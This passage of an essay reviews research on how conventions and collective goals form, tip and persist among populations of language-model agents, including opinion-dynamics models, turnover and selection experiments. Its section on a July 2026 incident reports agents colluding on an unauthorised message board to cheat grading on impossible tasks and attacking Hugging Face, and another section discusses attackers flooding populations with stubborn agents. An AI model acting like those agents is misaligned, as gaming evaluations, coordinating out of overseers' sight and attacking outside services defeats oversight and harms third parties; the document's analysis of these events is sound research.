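Let *m* be the number of agents supporting opinion A minus the number supporting B, divided by the total, so that *m* runs from −1 to 1. For almost all models and opinions, the chance that an agent chose A fitted one curve:

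*P*(A) = ½{1 + tanh[*β*(*m* + *h*)]}

Here *β* is the strength of conformity and *h* is the model's bias towards A. The curve has the same S shape as the one Macy and Evtushenko used for slightly unpredictable rioters. It also appears in the theory of magnets, where *β* describes how strongly atoms align with one another and *h* is an external magnetic field.

The population is in equilibrium when *m* = tanh[*β*(*m* + *h*)]. If conformity is weak or bias is strong, this equation has one solution, on the side that the model prefers. But a second stable solution, on the opposite side, exists when *β* is greater than 1 and

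|*h*| < √(1 − 1/*β*) − (1/*β*) artanh √(1 − 1/*β*)

This requires a bias below 0.05 at *β* = 1.2, but only below 0.43 at *β* = 3. So a population of strong conformists can keep a convention even when each member clearly prefers the alternative.

When *β* = 2, the limit is 0.27. An agent with a bias of 0.1 chooses A 60% of the time when the others are evenly split, but only 3% of the time when they all support B. A population that starts at B therefore stays there, with about 96% support for B. With a bias of 0.4, an agent chooses A 8% of the time when the others all support B. That is enough to start a recovery, because each agent that switches to A makes the others more likely to switch.

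De Marzo and colleagues call the trapped state misaligned, meaning that the group holds the opposite of the opinion it would reach from an even split. A group stuck on dogs when the model prefers cats is misaligned in this sense, so the word doesn't imply that anyone is harmed. More than 60% of the opinion pairs met the condition for trapping with Gemma 3 27B, about 60% with a Gemini model and about 30% with GPT-5 mini. To check the theory, the researchers started populations with 95% of agents on the wrong side, using 20 pairs for each model. The formula correctly separated the pairs that stayed there from those that recovered.

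Adding agents that never change their opinion gives the tipping point. If there are *z* of them for every ordinary agent, and *M* is the balance of opinion among all agents together, the equilibrium condition becomes

*M* = tanh[*β*(*M* + *h*)] + *z*(*s* − *M*)

where *s* is 1 if the stubborn agents support A and −1 if they support B. The population tips at the value of *z* where the old solution disappears. In the example with *β* = 2 and *h* = 0.1, it would take 15 stubborn agents to move 50 ordinary ones from A to B, and only six to move them back. That is the same asymmetry that Ashery and colleagues found between preferred and less preferred letters.

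But someone has to send those six. Without them, ordinary agents keep supporting B after the original 15 have left, because each still sees a list on which nearly everyone supports B. No agent remembers the attack, so its only trace is in the opinions that the agents currently show one another. Chance will eventually move any finite population away from B, but this can take a very long time.

An experiment with Gemma confirmed that some opinions can be trapped and others cannot. De Marzo and colleagues added 35 stubborn agents to 50 ordinary ones to push them from "gender self-identification" to "biological sex classification", and the group kept the new opinion after the 35 had gone. On renewable energy, the group returned to its original opinion even after facing 225 stubborn agents. The number of agents needed to overturn an opinion is therefore separate from how long the change lasts,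 and a governing body needs to know both. An opinion that changes easily but later recovers may be safer than one that resists for longer and then stays overturned.

The agents in these experiments had little information besides the list. They saw no arguments, and the researchers turned off or minimised step-by-step reasoning in the models capable of it. An agent with more information, or more time to think, might conform less. But the larger model in each of three families usually conformed more than the smaller one, so greater capability does not obviously protect against conformity. The curve kept its shape under five wordings of the prompt, but *β* and *h* changed enough to move some opinion pairs across the boundary.

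### Dissenters that move around

All these tests let every agent meet or see every other. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (Shymanski, Springer and Sen, 2026) instead gives agents fixed neighbours and lets dissenters travel among them. The agents don't use a language model. Each ordinary agent simply adopts whichever of two options has been more common among its neighbours, counting the current step and the steps it remembers. It stays in one place on a grid, or on a ring with some shortcuts, unless a neighbouring dissenter swaps places with it, which can happen at any step.

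Stationary dissenters had to make up 28% to 40% of the population to bring half of it over to their option. When each dissenter had a 10% chance of moving at every step, 12% to 18% was enough. A stationary dissenter can only influence the same few neighbours, who may never see enough dissent to switch. Moving dissenters sometimes gather by chance around an agent that had been safely in the majority, convert it, and move on. The converted agent can then influence its own neighbours.

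Giving the dissenters more time lowered the threshold, while longer memory raised it, though each additional step of memory added less. Shymanski and colleagues found that in most configurations the dissenters would eventually win, whatever their number. A tipping point measured over 200 steps is therefore only the share of dissenters needed to win within 200 steps, and a smaller group could win given more time. The same caution applies to Ashery's experiment, which gave most populations 30 rounds to switch.

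The tipping point depends on dissenters' positions in the network as well as on movement. Passaro and colleagues tested four models in naming games among 10,000 simulated agents, using socially loaded words such as "husband" and "wife". On a network where a few agents had many connections, the median tipping point was 16% when dissenters were placed at random, 3% when they held the best-connected positions, and 35% when they held the least connected ones.

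For most of the models, conventions were also easier to overturn when agents had fixed partners than when any two agents could meet. With Phi-4, the median share of dissenting agents needed to overturn a preferred word was 29% when any two could meet and 13% when each agent had only four partners. With Llama 3.1, the share rose from 24% to 31%.

Moving only the dissenters around makes a convention easier to overturn, while mixing everybody often makes it harder. This may be because Shymanski's ordinary agents never move, so a dissenter can find a small neighbourhood and convert it, whereas full mixing leaves no neighbourhoods. If so, the risky arrangement is one where most agents work in settled teams and a few circulate among them, as a shared assistant or an auditing agent would.

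A long memory helps a convention withstand dissenting agents, but it can also prevent a common convention from forming. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert gave 16 agents three fixed partners each and ten letters to choose from. The longer the agents' memories, the more rival letters stayed in use. In tightly clustered networks, agents with a memory of ten rounds settled quickly, after about 190 pairings, but different clusters often settled on different letters. Partners matched about 89% of the time, so an observer who tracked only matches could easily have thought that the whole group agreed.

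### What a governing body could predict

For a given model, prompt and pair of options, an operator can estimate *β* and *h* without running a population, by showing a single agent made-up lists of other agents' opinions and recording its answers. The operator can then use the theory to predict which option a group will prefer, whether it can get stuck on the other option, and roughly how many stubborn agents would push it to that other option. Predicted and observed tipping points agreed well in the tests by De Marzo and colleagues. The operator would have to repeat the measurements after every change of model or prompt, and would also need to know which agents interact with each other.

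Even a correct threshold is a poor measure of how hard an attack would be. Finding 250 committed dissenters in a human organisation of 1,000 people is hard, but an attacker may be able to start 250 agents in minutes. The attacker may also need fewer than that, because each agent responds to the opinions it sees, so a small group that posts more often than the others has the influence of a larger one. A defender could use the same methods by planting agents that never abandon the existing convention.

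Results about names may not carry over to goals with real consequences. Conventions do form outside the laboratory. Baronchelli (2026), in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, describes agents in a simulated world who began to call independent reviewers "cold hands", although nobody had asked for new expressions or rewarded them. In *AI agents in the wild spontaneously develop shared vocabularies* (2026), Baronchelli and co-authors followed new names through more than 2.5 million messages in simulated towns, grid worlds and a public social network. Few of the many names agents coined became shared, and agents close to the inventor were the most likely to adopt them. An open-ended population therefore seems more like a set of neighbourhoods than 24 agents paired at random.

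Agents can conform even when a question has a correct answer. Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, reports that models which passed a simple visual test on their own gave wrong answers under pressure from a majority, and that the same pressure can lead them to adopt unsafe values. A strong prior preference does seem to help agents resist, as with renewable energy. Among Passaro's socially loaded words, between one and 32 committed agents in 10,000 could overturn some of Llama's less preferred words, while a few other conventions gave way only when every agent was committed to the alternative.

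Unlike names, goals can also differ in how much agents gain from them. Suppose that matching on A still earns 100 points, matching on B earns only 40, and a mismatch still loses 50. If a share *p* of its partners choose A, an agent does better with A when 150*p* − 50 > 40 − 90*p*, or when *p* is above 37.5%. It will stay with A until more than 62.5% of its partners have left, so a goal that earns agents more than the alternative is harder to overturn than an arbitrary name. If the rewards are swapped, so that A earns 40 and B earns 100, agents gain by leaving A once more than 37.5% of their partners have left. An operator faces this second case when it wants agents to report their own mistakes but hiding them earns a better score.

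## Can a collective goal survive when its members are replaced?

Unlike dissenters, who overturn a convention by refusing to follow it, ordinary newcomers can weaken a collective goal without opposing it. They arrive without the goal and need time to pick it up, so if they arrive fast enough, much of the population is always still learning it.

Control engineers study this problem in what they call open multi-agent systems, networks whose members join and leave while a process is running. The members are typically sensors, vehicles or household devices, and each one's state is a single number, such as its estimate of a temperature. Most theory about multi-agent systems assumes a fixed membership. Monnoyer de Galland, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Descriptors in Open Multi-Agent Systems for Gossip Interactions and Beyond*, accept that assumption when arrivals are rare enough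 for the group to settle between them, but point out that it may not hold for large groups. If every member has the same small chance of failing in a given hour, a group of 10,000 has on average a hundred times as many failures per hour as a group of 100, and it may never go long enough without one to settle.

### How much turnover can a group absorb?

Franceschelli and Frasca (2019), in *Stability of Open Multi-Agent Systems and Applications to Dynamic Consensus*, proved that a network of agents can stay near its equilibrium despite constant turnover if it meets two conditions. While the membership is fixed, the network's possible states must move closer together over time, and each round of arrivals and departures must have a limited effect. The convergence then offsets the disturbances enough to keep the network within a bounded distance of the equilibrium.

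An illustration with invented numbers makes the balance visible. Suppose that each member's commitment to a goal is a number between 0 and 1. At every step, each member closes a fraction *c* of its remaining distance to 1. Then a random fraction *r* of the members leaves, and newcomers with a commitment of 0 take their places. If the average was *a* before the step, it is (1 − *r*)[*a* + *c*(1 − *a*)] afterwards, and it stops changing at

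*a* = (1 − *r*)*c* / (*c* + *r* − *rc*)

With *c* = 0.2, the average settles at 0.79 when turnover is 5% per step and at 0.44 when it is 20%. Without turnover it would reach 1, so steady turnover keeps the average below 1.

No member has abandoned the goal in this example. A member that has stayed for ten steps is at 0.89 and still rising, and the average is lower only because many others arrived recently. Someone who measured only the average might wrongly conclude that the group had adopted a weaker goal.

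An operator could raise the average by making members learn faster or by preparing newcomers better. At 5% turnover, raising the average from 0.79 to 0.90 requires a *c* of 0.47, more than twice the original value. Starting newcomers at 0.5 instead of 0 would raise it almost as much without changing *c*.

The theorem covers much more complicated networks and depends on four numbers. The strength of the pull is *γ*: with a fixed membership, one step must shrink the distance between any two states of the network to at most *γ* times what it was, where *γ* is less than 1. In the illustration *γ* is 0.8. *B* limits how far the equilibrium itself can move in one step, and *H* limits how far from the equilibrium newcomers can start. Finally, *β* limits how quickly the group can shrink. Each step must leave at least *β*² times as many members as before, and *β* must be greater than *γ*. In the long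 run, the group's distance from its equilibrium is then at most

*R* = (*B* + *H*) / (1 − *γ*/*β*)

Distance here is the root mean square over the members, so that groups of different sizes are comparable.

Shrinking has to be limited, even though departures bring in no ignorant newcomers, because the members that leave may be the ones that had already reached the goal. When *γ* is 0.8, the group can lose up to 36% of its members in a step. A loss of 36% could raise the remaining members' average distance from the goal by a quarter, which would cancel the pull completely.

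*R* is an upper bound and can be far above the true distance. For the illustration with 5% turnover, *R* is 1.12 when states are distances from the target, while the true distance is 0.36. That bound is useless as a guarantee, because even a group made up entirely of newcomers would be at a distance of only 1. The theorem is more useful for identifying what an operator has to control and for ruling out errors that accumulate without limit as members come and go.

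Some designs do risk such a pile-up. Franceschelli and Frasca give the example of a power grid in which each device estimates the average planned consumption of all devices by exchanging estimates with its neighbours. Some algorithms find the exact average in a fixed group, but only if every device starts correctly, so they accumulate errors whenever devices join or leave. Franceschelli and Frasca analyse an alternative that also pulls each device's estimate back towards its own reading at every step. This makes old errors fade but reduces accuracy.

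If two connected devices read 0 and 10, the true average is 5. When each device moves its estimate 10% of the way back to its own reading and 20% of the way towards the other's estimate at every step, the estimates settle at 4 and 6. Cutting the 10% to 2% brings them to about 4.8 and 5.2, but up to 98% of any error then survives each step, compared with 90% before. AI agents may face a similar tradeoff. Agents that reread their original instructions at every step would recover quickly from a newcomer's mistake, but their differences would also last longer.

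### Agreement on something else

In both examples, each member can return to something outside the group, either a target or a reading of its own. Hendrickx and Martin (2017), in *Open Multi-Agent Systems*, studied groups whose members can rely only on one another. At each step, either two random members meet and both adopt the average of their values, or a newcomer replaces a random member. If no one is replaced, these meetings, which engineers call gossip, bring everyone to the same value.

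With replacement, the group never fully agrees. Let *p* be the chance that a given step is a replacement, *n* the number of members and *σ*² the variance of the values that newcomers bring. The expected variance within the group settles at

*σ*² · 2*p*(*n* − 1) / (*p* + 2*n* − 1)

which is close to *pσ*² in a large group. In Hendrickx and Martin's example, with 25 members and one replacement in every 20 steps, the typical disagreement is 22% of the spread among newcomers. Making replacement five times rarer would only cut this to about 10%, because the spread falls with the square root of *p*. Adding members doesn't help either, as long as each member gossips and leaves at the same rate as before.

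The value a group agrees on survives replacement less well than the agreement itself. Averaging two members' values leaves the group's average unchanged, so gossip cannot restore the original value once replacement has shifted it. If 25 members all start at 10 and newcomers arrive with values around 0, the expected average falls to 3.6 after 25 replacements and below 0.5 after 75. Throughout this change, members' values are typically much closer to one another than to a newcomer's. An observer who checked only whether the group agreed would see little sign that its founders' value was disappearing.

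Whether this counts as failure depends on whose goal the group is supposed to keep. Monnoyer de Galland and colleagues note that the correct answer in an open system may depend on its current members, in which case the system needs to discard information from departed members. For example, a network that estimates current power consumption should discard data from devices that have left. But a charity whose founders committed it to one cause presumably should not shift to whatever cause its newest members prefer.

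### Which convention lasts longest?

None of this applies directly to conventions. If every step pulls all possible states of a fixed group closer together, the group can have only one equilibrium. But a naming game has at least two, such as everyone saying A and everyone saying B, and these states don't move closer together.

Two game theory papers deal with this case: *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* by Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993) and *The Evolution of Conventions* by Young (1993). In both, agents usually choose the best reply to what others have recently done, but occasionally choose at random. A random choice can stand for a mistake, an experiment or the arrival of a newcomer who doesn't know the convention.

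Suppose that two agents each earn 3 points if both say A, 2 if both say B and nothing if they differ. The word that earns more points is again harder to replace. In a population that says B, about 40% of agents must switch by chance before the rest want to follow, compared with about 60% in a population that says A.

The difference of 20 percentage points has a large effect. Suppose each of 12 agents has a 5% chance per round of being replaced by a newcomer that uses the other word. Everyone else plays the best reply to the previous round, so newcomers too few to tip the group will conform one round later. Moving the group from B to A takes five newcomers in the same round, which happens about once in 5,400 rounds, while moving it from A to B takes eight, which happens about once in 62 million. The group will therefore visit both conventions, but will be at B in only about one round in 11,000.

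As random choices become rarer, the share of time spent at A approaches 100%. Economists call such a state stochastically stable. This kind of persistence differs from those discussed so far because the convention does break down occasionally, but it lasts longer than the alternatives.

The convention that lasts longest need not be the one with the highest payoff. Suppose an agent now loses 2 points when it says A to a partner who says B, and the other payoffs are unchanged. Saying A is then better than saying B only if more than 57% of the others say A. Everyone would still score higher if all said A than if all said B, but A is now risky, because once 43% of the population switches to B, the rest do better by switching too. Random turnover will therefore favour B in the long run. A collective goal has the same weakness if its followers lose out when others don't cooperate.

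The long-run outcome may also take too long to arrive for it to matter. With 120 agents instead of 12, and the original payoffs, the expected wait before the group moves from B to A is more than a trillion trillion rounds. In practice, a large population whose members all meet one another keeps whichever convention it adopted first.

That conclusion depends on newcomers arriving independently of one another, which is the assumption that AI agents are most likely to break. An operator who upgrades half of a population overnight brings in many newcomers with the same habits. If they favour the other word, there are enough of them to end B immediately, though not A. Shared habits can also reverse the prediction about which convention lasts longer. Suppose training has led newcomers to favour B, so that the chance that an agent is replaced by one that uses the other word is still 5% when A is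 established but only 0.1% when B is. In a group of 12, B would then last about 20,000 times as long as A, despite its lower payoff.

Young's version of the model separates the convention from its members more sharply. Players are drawn afresh from a large pool each round, and each bases its choice on a sample of recent plays. The convention can continue even if every player is new in every round, because newcomers learn it from the record of earlier plays.

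### An arbitrary tradition in a dark room

In *The Perpetuation of an Arbitrary Tradition Through Several Generations of a Laboratory Microculture* (1961), Jacobs and Campbell tested how long human groups would keep up a tradition with no basis in fact. They used an optical illusion in which a stationary point of light in a dark room appears to move. People judging alone typically say it moves about four inches. Jacobs and Campbell placed confederates in small groups and had them announce distances of 15 or 16 inches. After every 30 judgments, a newcomer replaced one member, starting with the confederates.

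The newcomers gave much higher estimates than people did on their own, and they passed these on to others who had never met a confederate. Traces of this tradition lasted for four or five generations after the last confederate had left, but eventually the groups gave ordinary estimates again.

This resembles the gossip model more than the model with a target. Newcomers brought their own perception of about four inches, and once the confederates had left, nothing pulled the group back towards 16. If each generation kept 60% of the exaggeration it inherited, for example, an initial excess of 12 inches would shrink to less than one inch after five generations, even though each generation copied its predecessors fairly closely.

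The tradition in the experiment contradicted what people saw, and they gained nothing by following it and faced no punishment for abandoning it. A goal that rewards its followers should last longer. Other conditions favoured the tradition, because only one person left at a time and each newcomer could listen to people who already knew it. An operator who replaces a whole team of agents at once removes that opportunity, unless the old team leaves records.

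For AI agents, the counterpart of a person's own perception is what the model tends to do without guidance from the group. If the analogy holds, a goal close to that default could survive many replacements with little support, while a goal far from it would need to be renewed in each generation.

### Twelve hundred agents and a message board

A far larger and messier case comes from July 2026, when OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test, intending each to work alone. About 1,200 found a place where they could leave messages for one another. Between 8 and 13 July they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what happened in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The three work at METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from AI, and spent six days at OpenAI with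 access to the message board and about 1,300 transcripts.

About 95% of the agents were copies of a single internal research model. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve in the permitted way, and they worked together to get a passing grade anyway. About 700 later attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to try to learn how the grading worked.

The board began with one agent's request for help, and within a few hours more than 50 agents were using it. The first agent had a limited compute budget. About ten hours later, a successor appeared with the same task and a much larger budget, and the first agent sent it a file of notes and unfinished projects. The successor then handed out hundreds of assignments, and many of the agents that accepted them delegated parts to others. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had received work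 that traced back to the successor.

The successor issued about 10% of all assignments while it was active, and other agents led the attack on Hugging Face. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* overstates the successor's power when it describes the result as a "sprawling hierarchy" with the successor as its new boss.

Agents also developed rules for sharing work. An agent could own a resource, ask others to hold off or veto a plan. Once, the owner of a shared file stopped responding and the file disappeared. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to use it because only the owner had the right to. It looked up how the group had handled an earlier absence, announced a countdown, received no objection and restored the file. When the owner came back, it thanked the teammate and left the new arrangement in place. Other agents followed the rules less carefully,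 including one that gave the rest about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan before going ahead.

Some conventions took more than one attempt to catch on. On 9 July an agent created a personal mailbox and announced it, but nobody ever wrote to it. Another agent apparently had the same idea independently about five hours later. Its mailbox came into use slowly, and by the next day agents were copying the practice from one another.

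At least one project outlasted the agents that began it. Several agents near the end of their budgets had tried to find out how the grading worked, and their efforts died down when their runs ended. A successor agent later read their reports, decided the question was important and appointed a series of new owners, who recruited more volunteers.

A mistaken belief also persisted. Agents had concluded from a published paper that a grader would read the record of their work and reject improperly obtained answers. OpenAI used no such grader, but the founder passed the belief to its successor, and much of the collective effort went into trying to defeat one. Similarly, Jacobs and Campbell's volunteers reported movement that they would not have seen on their own.

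Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process ended their runs, because none had been discussing an approaching end. The eleven agents they identified as the attack's main coordinators had all stopped by early that day. Activity had already fallen sharply when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

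### Did the collective outlast its members?

Grinbaum (2026) argues in *The Hermon Moment* that these agents formed a social entity, which the paper calls the Board to distinguish it from the message board. The agents created the Board through thousands of requests, replies and promises, and it then constrained what each of them did. Grinbaum calls this loop self-transcendence. The paper also claims that the Board was persistent, meaning that its conventions, projects and assignments survived when individual agents were replaced.

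The evidence for persistence is good but limited. The founder's work continued under its successor, an abandoned project found new owners, and mailboxes spread to agents that had not invented them. Wijk and colleagues also found signs that a group of agents active after the period they studied rediscovered the board and adopted the earlier group's method of proving who wrote a message. That convention may have passed between the groups through the written record, as in Young's model.

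But in the main handover both agents were running at the same time. The founder could answer questions, and it was still active later that day. When a large group of agents disappeared without warning, the attack lost momentum. The record of 8 to 13 July is therefore evidence that a collective goal can survive when members are replaced gradually, but it gives little reason to expect the goal to survive when many leave at once.

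The fall in activity does not prove that the collective depended on its coordinators either. Ordinary members stopped at the same moment, so there would have been fewer messages even if the remaining agents had been as committed as before. The attack had also produced little that would help fool the imagined grader, which gave the remaining agents less reason to continue. On 13 July, some of them returned to earlier projects under a new coordinator. A clean test would stop only the coordinators.

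A more serious objection is that there may have been no collective goal to preserve. Nearly all the agents were copies of one model, many had impossible tasks, and a general way to cheat would have helped them all. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had not been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. According to these classifications, which the researchers did not have time to check closely, 97 of the 100 showed an interest in the grading and only 21 mentioned helping peers or the collective.

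On this reading, the goal seems to persist because each new agent has the same private goal. It wouldn't be emergent, because any single agent in that position would also want a passing grade.

Some behaviour is harder to explain this way. Agents published discoveries that did not help with their own tasks, and Wijk and colleagues noticed no free-riding. Several ran experiments whose results would reach the board only after their own runs had ended. One agent promised to try something that would probably ruin its own task, then wanted to delay, and another agent reminded it of the promise. The first agent's reasoning included "We should obey collective", and the agent appears to have gone ahead. Grinbaum treats this exchange as evidence that the Board had practical authority, because the agent accepted a commitment to the group as a reason to act against its own interest.

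It is less clear that the agent had much left to sacrifice. In its message, the other agent argued that the first had already spoiled its chance of a valid score and would lose nothing by helping. Another volunteer reasoned that its own prospects were "maybe already near zero". The agent that first proposed one kind of risky experiment withdrew its own attempt shortly before finishing, because it judged that the danger to its task outweighed the likely gain. These agents seem to have valued the group's success, but they were most willing to give up what they no longer expected to use.

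A third explanation is that the agents' helpfulness came from training. OpenAI trains models to work together on some tasks, and believes the unauthorised communication began as a generalisation of that training. If so, the agents arrived with a habit of cooperating, and the board gave them a place to use it.

Grinbaum concedes that the Board fell short of the agency that philosophers attribute to corporations, because it had porous boundaries, no unified way of making decisions and no mechanism for holding it responsible. Grinbaum also concedes that the agents' written reasoning may not reflect what caused their behaviour. It is also unclear how representative the quoted exchanges are, because AI systems selected many of them from a record too large for people to read.

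The group's immediate aims kept changing. In the first hours, most messages concerned legitimate solutions, although the agents were not supposed to be cooperating on them. By 10 July most were about deceiving the imagined grader, and by the afternoon of 11 July about 60% concerned Hugging Face. If anything stayed fixed, it was that agents chose projects by whether they might lead to a passing grade. Even that criterion had loosened for some of them. OpenAI describes agents that stopped reasoning about their own tasks and instead pursued access and information that might be useful to the collective. Of all the aims in the incident, helping the collective in this way is the strongest candidate for an emergent goal.

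An earlier event helps to separate these explanations. Agents had been using a similar message board before July. OpenAI responded to an outage by rebuilding the system that hosted the board, which erased every message. The company restarted the tests on 7 July, and by the following afternoon agents were communicating again. The new agents had no messages to inherit and no coordinators to instruct them, so the collective cannot have survived through its records that time. The model and the kind of task were enough to produce another collective.

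This favours the explanations based on training and shared incentives, which imply a more durable pattern. A goal that depends on records and relationships can disappear when everyone leaves at once. But if each newcomer arrives with the same disposition and meets the same problem, the goal will survive even complete replacement, though a change in the tasks might remove it. Nobody has tested whether it would by giving newcomers solvable tasks and an existing board. The 93% figure suggests that few such agents would join, but it is not conclusive, because agents that solved their tasks quickly had less reason to look for help and may never have found the board.

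## What happens when successful agents are copied and others dropped?

Operators tend to keep and copy the agents that perform well and drop the rest. Selection is the change in a population caused by copying or keeping some kinds of agents more often than others. Unlike random replacement, which removes agents regardless of how they behave, selection pushes the population in one direction for as long as one kind does better. A collective goal can disappear this way even if no agent gives it up, because the agents that served it leave fewer copies.

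### A rule for copying

Suppose that many people each use an AI agent and occasionally compare it with someone else's. A common assumption in evolutionary game theory is that the user of agent *i* switches to a copy of agent *j* with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−*b*(*p*ⱼ − *p*ᵢ)))

where *p*ᵢ and *p*ⱼ are the two agents' payoffs and *b* is the strength of selection. If *b* = 5 and *j* earned 0.2 more than *i*, the user switches with probability 0.73. People make mistakes, so in the opposite case the user of the better agent switches to the worse one with probability 0.27. When *b* is zero, payoffs make no difference and the mix of agents changes only by chance.

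Small advantages add up quickly. Suppose that 1% of agents are selfish, that they always earn 0.2 more than the others, and that every user makes one comparison per generation. With *b* = 5, a selfish share of *s* grows on average by 0.46*s*(1 − *s*) per generation. Selfish agents are in the majority after 12 generations and make up 99% of the population after 20.

Successful agents can spread even while making everyone poorer. In a public goods game, each of *n* agents either keeps one unit or contributes it to a pool. The pool is doubled and split equally among all *n* agents, including those who kept their unit. A contributor gets back only 2/*n* of its unit, so it loses 0.5 in a group of four and 0.97 in a group of 64. Yet each agent ends up with two units if all contribute and only one if none do. If users copy whichever agents earned more, non-contributors will spread and each agent's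 payoff will fall from two units towards one.

### Cooperative and selfish instructions

In 2026, researchers applied this copying rule to hundreds of simulated agents in the public goods game and two other social dilemmas. In the collective-risk game, a group suffers a loss unless enough members contribute to prevent it. In the common-pool game, agents draw on a shared resource that they can exhaust. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini were told to be either cooperative or selfish, wrote strategies, and then turned them into program code. A user who copied another adopted that user's model and attitude. The agents played in groups of four or 64, and the researchers ran each simulation 100 times for 2,000 generations.

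Welfare in the table is the share of the possible gain that the population achieved, measured from the worst outcome. Selection was weak at *b* = 0.25 and strong at *b* = 4.

| Game | Group size | Cooperative strategies, weak → strong selection | Welfare, weak → strong selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 4 | 53% → 18% | 71% → 49% |
| Public goods | 64 | 23% → 4% | 19% → 1% |
| Collective risk | 4 | 26% → 24% | 67% → 56% |
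| Collective risk | 64 | 24% → 3% | 26% → 24% |
| Common pool | 4 | 61% → 12% | 83% → 94% |
| Common pool | 64 | 36% → 6% | 24% → 8% |

In groups of 64 under strong selection, selfish GPT-5.4 Mini strategies took over, making up 86% of the population in the public goods game, 93% in the collective-risk game and 61% in the common-pool game. Cooperation did better in small groups, partly because a group of four sometimes consists entirely of cooperators, who then earn more than most other agents, so others copy them.

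In the common-pool game with groups of four, stronger selection nearly eliminated the cooperative strategies, but oddly, welfare rose. Selfish Gemini strategies had taken over 87% of the population, and they did well together in small groups. They were also much more likely to open by cooperating than the selfish strategies of the other two models. The population was preserving the resource better than before, but an operator who looked only at the agents' instructions would have concluded that it had turned against the common good.

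The simulations leave out much that could help cooperation. Agents could not communicate, and their strategies were fixed in code. Users could see what others earned and switched at no cost, whereas real customers may stay with a familiar product for years.

### Ten generations of donors

Selection can also favour generosity if agents can find out how others have behaved. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had groups of 12 agents play a donor game. Each agent started with ten units. In every round, half of the agents could give some of their units to a partner, who received twice that amount. The donor saw how much its partner had given in the previous round, how much the recipient of that gift had given before that, and so on up to three rounds back. No two agents met twice, so agents could benefit from being generous only through their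 reputation.

After 12 rounds, the six agents with the most units survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own versions before the game restarted. Over ten generations, average earnings rose with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With Gemini 1.5 Flash, several runs improved for a while before cooperation collapsed. Average earnings fell slightly with GPT-4o. One GPT-4o agent in the first generation planned to open by giving 20%, and one in the tenth planned to give 6%.

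Even with Claude, cooperation became established in only three of the five runs. In those three, first-generation agents gave an average of 50% to 54% of their units, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a society needs a minimum level of initial generosity, but five runs are too few to estimate it. All three models date from 2024, so the ranking is weak evidence about current ones.

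It is also unclear how much of the change selection caused. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. If a model tends to make strategies more generous when it rewrites them, generosity will rise even if the survivors are picked at random.

### Separating selection from rewriting

The Price equation, a general description of evolutionary change, separates the two effects. Let *z* be a trait such as the share of its units that an agent gives away, *w* the number of agents in the next generation that descend from it (including itself if it survives), and Δ*z* the average difference between those descendants and the original. Then

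change in average *z* = [Cov(*w*, *z*) + Mean(*w*Δ*z*)] / Mean(*w*)

The covariance measures selection, and it is positive when agents with more of the trait leave more descendants. The other part measures how the trait changes as it is passed on. Suppose half of the agents give 60% and half give 40%, and the generous half leaves three times as many descendants. Selection alone raises the average from 50% to 55%. If rewriting adds another five points, the average reaches 60%, and an observer who sees only the total rise of ten points cannot tell how much each effect contributed.

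Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, therefore included a condition without selection. Each population had 20 agents, which all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent attempted the same arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers and earned 100 units for submitting an answer, right or wrong. In the accuracy market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the token market, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid one unit for each token (a word or part of a word) they wrote.

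Agents started with 1,000 units and left the market if their balance fell below zero. To replace a bankrupt agent, the researchers picked one of the five most profitable survivors and had the model rewrite that survivor's prompt. The neutral condition had no money, so the researchers removed two agents at random each round and randomly chose which prompts to rewrite. They ran each condition ten times.

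| Condition | Correct answers, first → last round | Tokens per answer, first → last round |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
| Token market | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
| Neutral | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

Accuracy collapsed in the token market because the model needs to write out its working to get such problems right, and that uses tokens. Nothing in the market rewarded wrong answers themselves. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between tokens and accuracy was 0.82. One prompt that evolved in this market began "You are a silent calculator". In eight of the ten runs, every agent in the final population descended from a single founding agent.

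No agent could have decided to cut corners for money, because the agents did not know the payment rule, received no feedback and had no memory of earlier rounds. The population still came to behave as if it aimed to answer cheaply, although the original prompt had described an arithmetic service. The process had probably not finished. At 160 tokens per answer, the average agent was still losing 60 units a round, so agents that gave even shorter answers would have had an advantage.

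In the neutral condition, accuracy rose by 29 points without any selection. With only ten runs, this rise was not statistically significant, but it suggests that rewriting tends to produce prompts that encourage more careful work. Rewriting may therefore account for part of the 57-point rise in the accuracy market, though probably for less than 29 points, because agents there were replaced less than half as often as in the neutral condition. In the token market, selection seems to have worked against the effect of rewriting. Accuracy there ended 27 points below where it started and 57 points below the neutral populations.

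### Does selection favour selfish agents?

Hendrycks argues that the most influential AI agents will tend to be selfish, because natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and tends to produce selfish behaviour. Natural selection operates wherever agents vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. Hendrycks expects AI agents to meet all three conditions, and expects competition between companies and between states to weaken the safety measures that might otherwise determine which agents spread.

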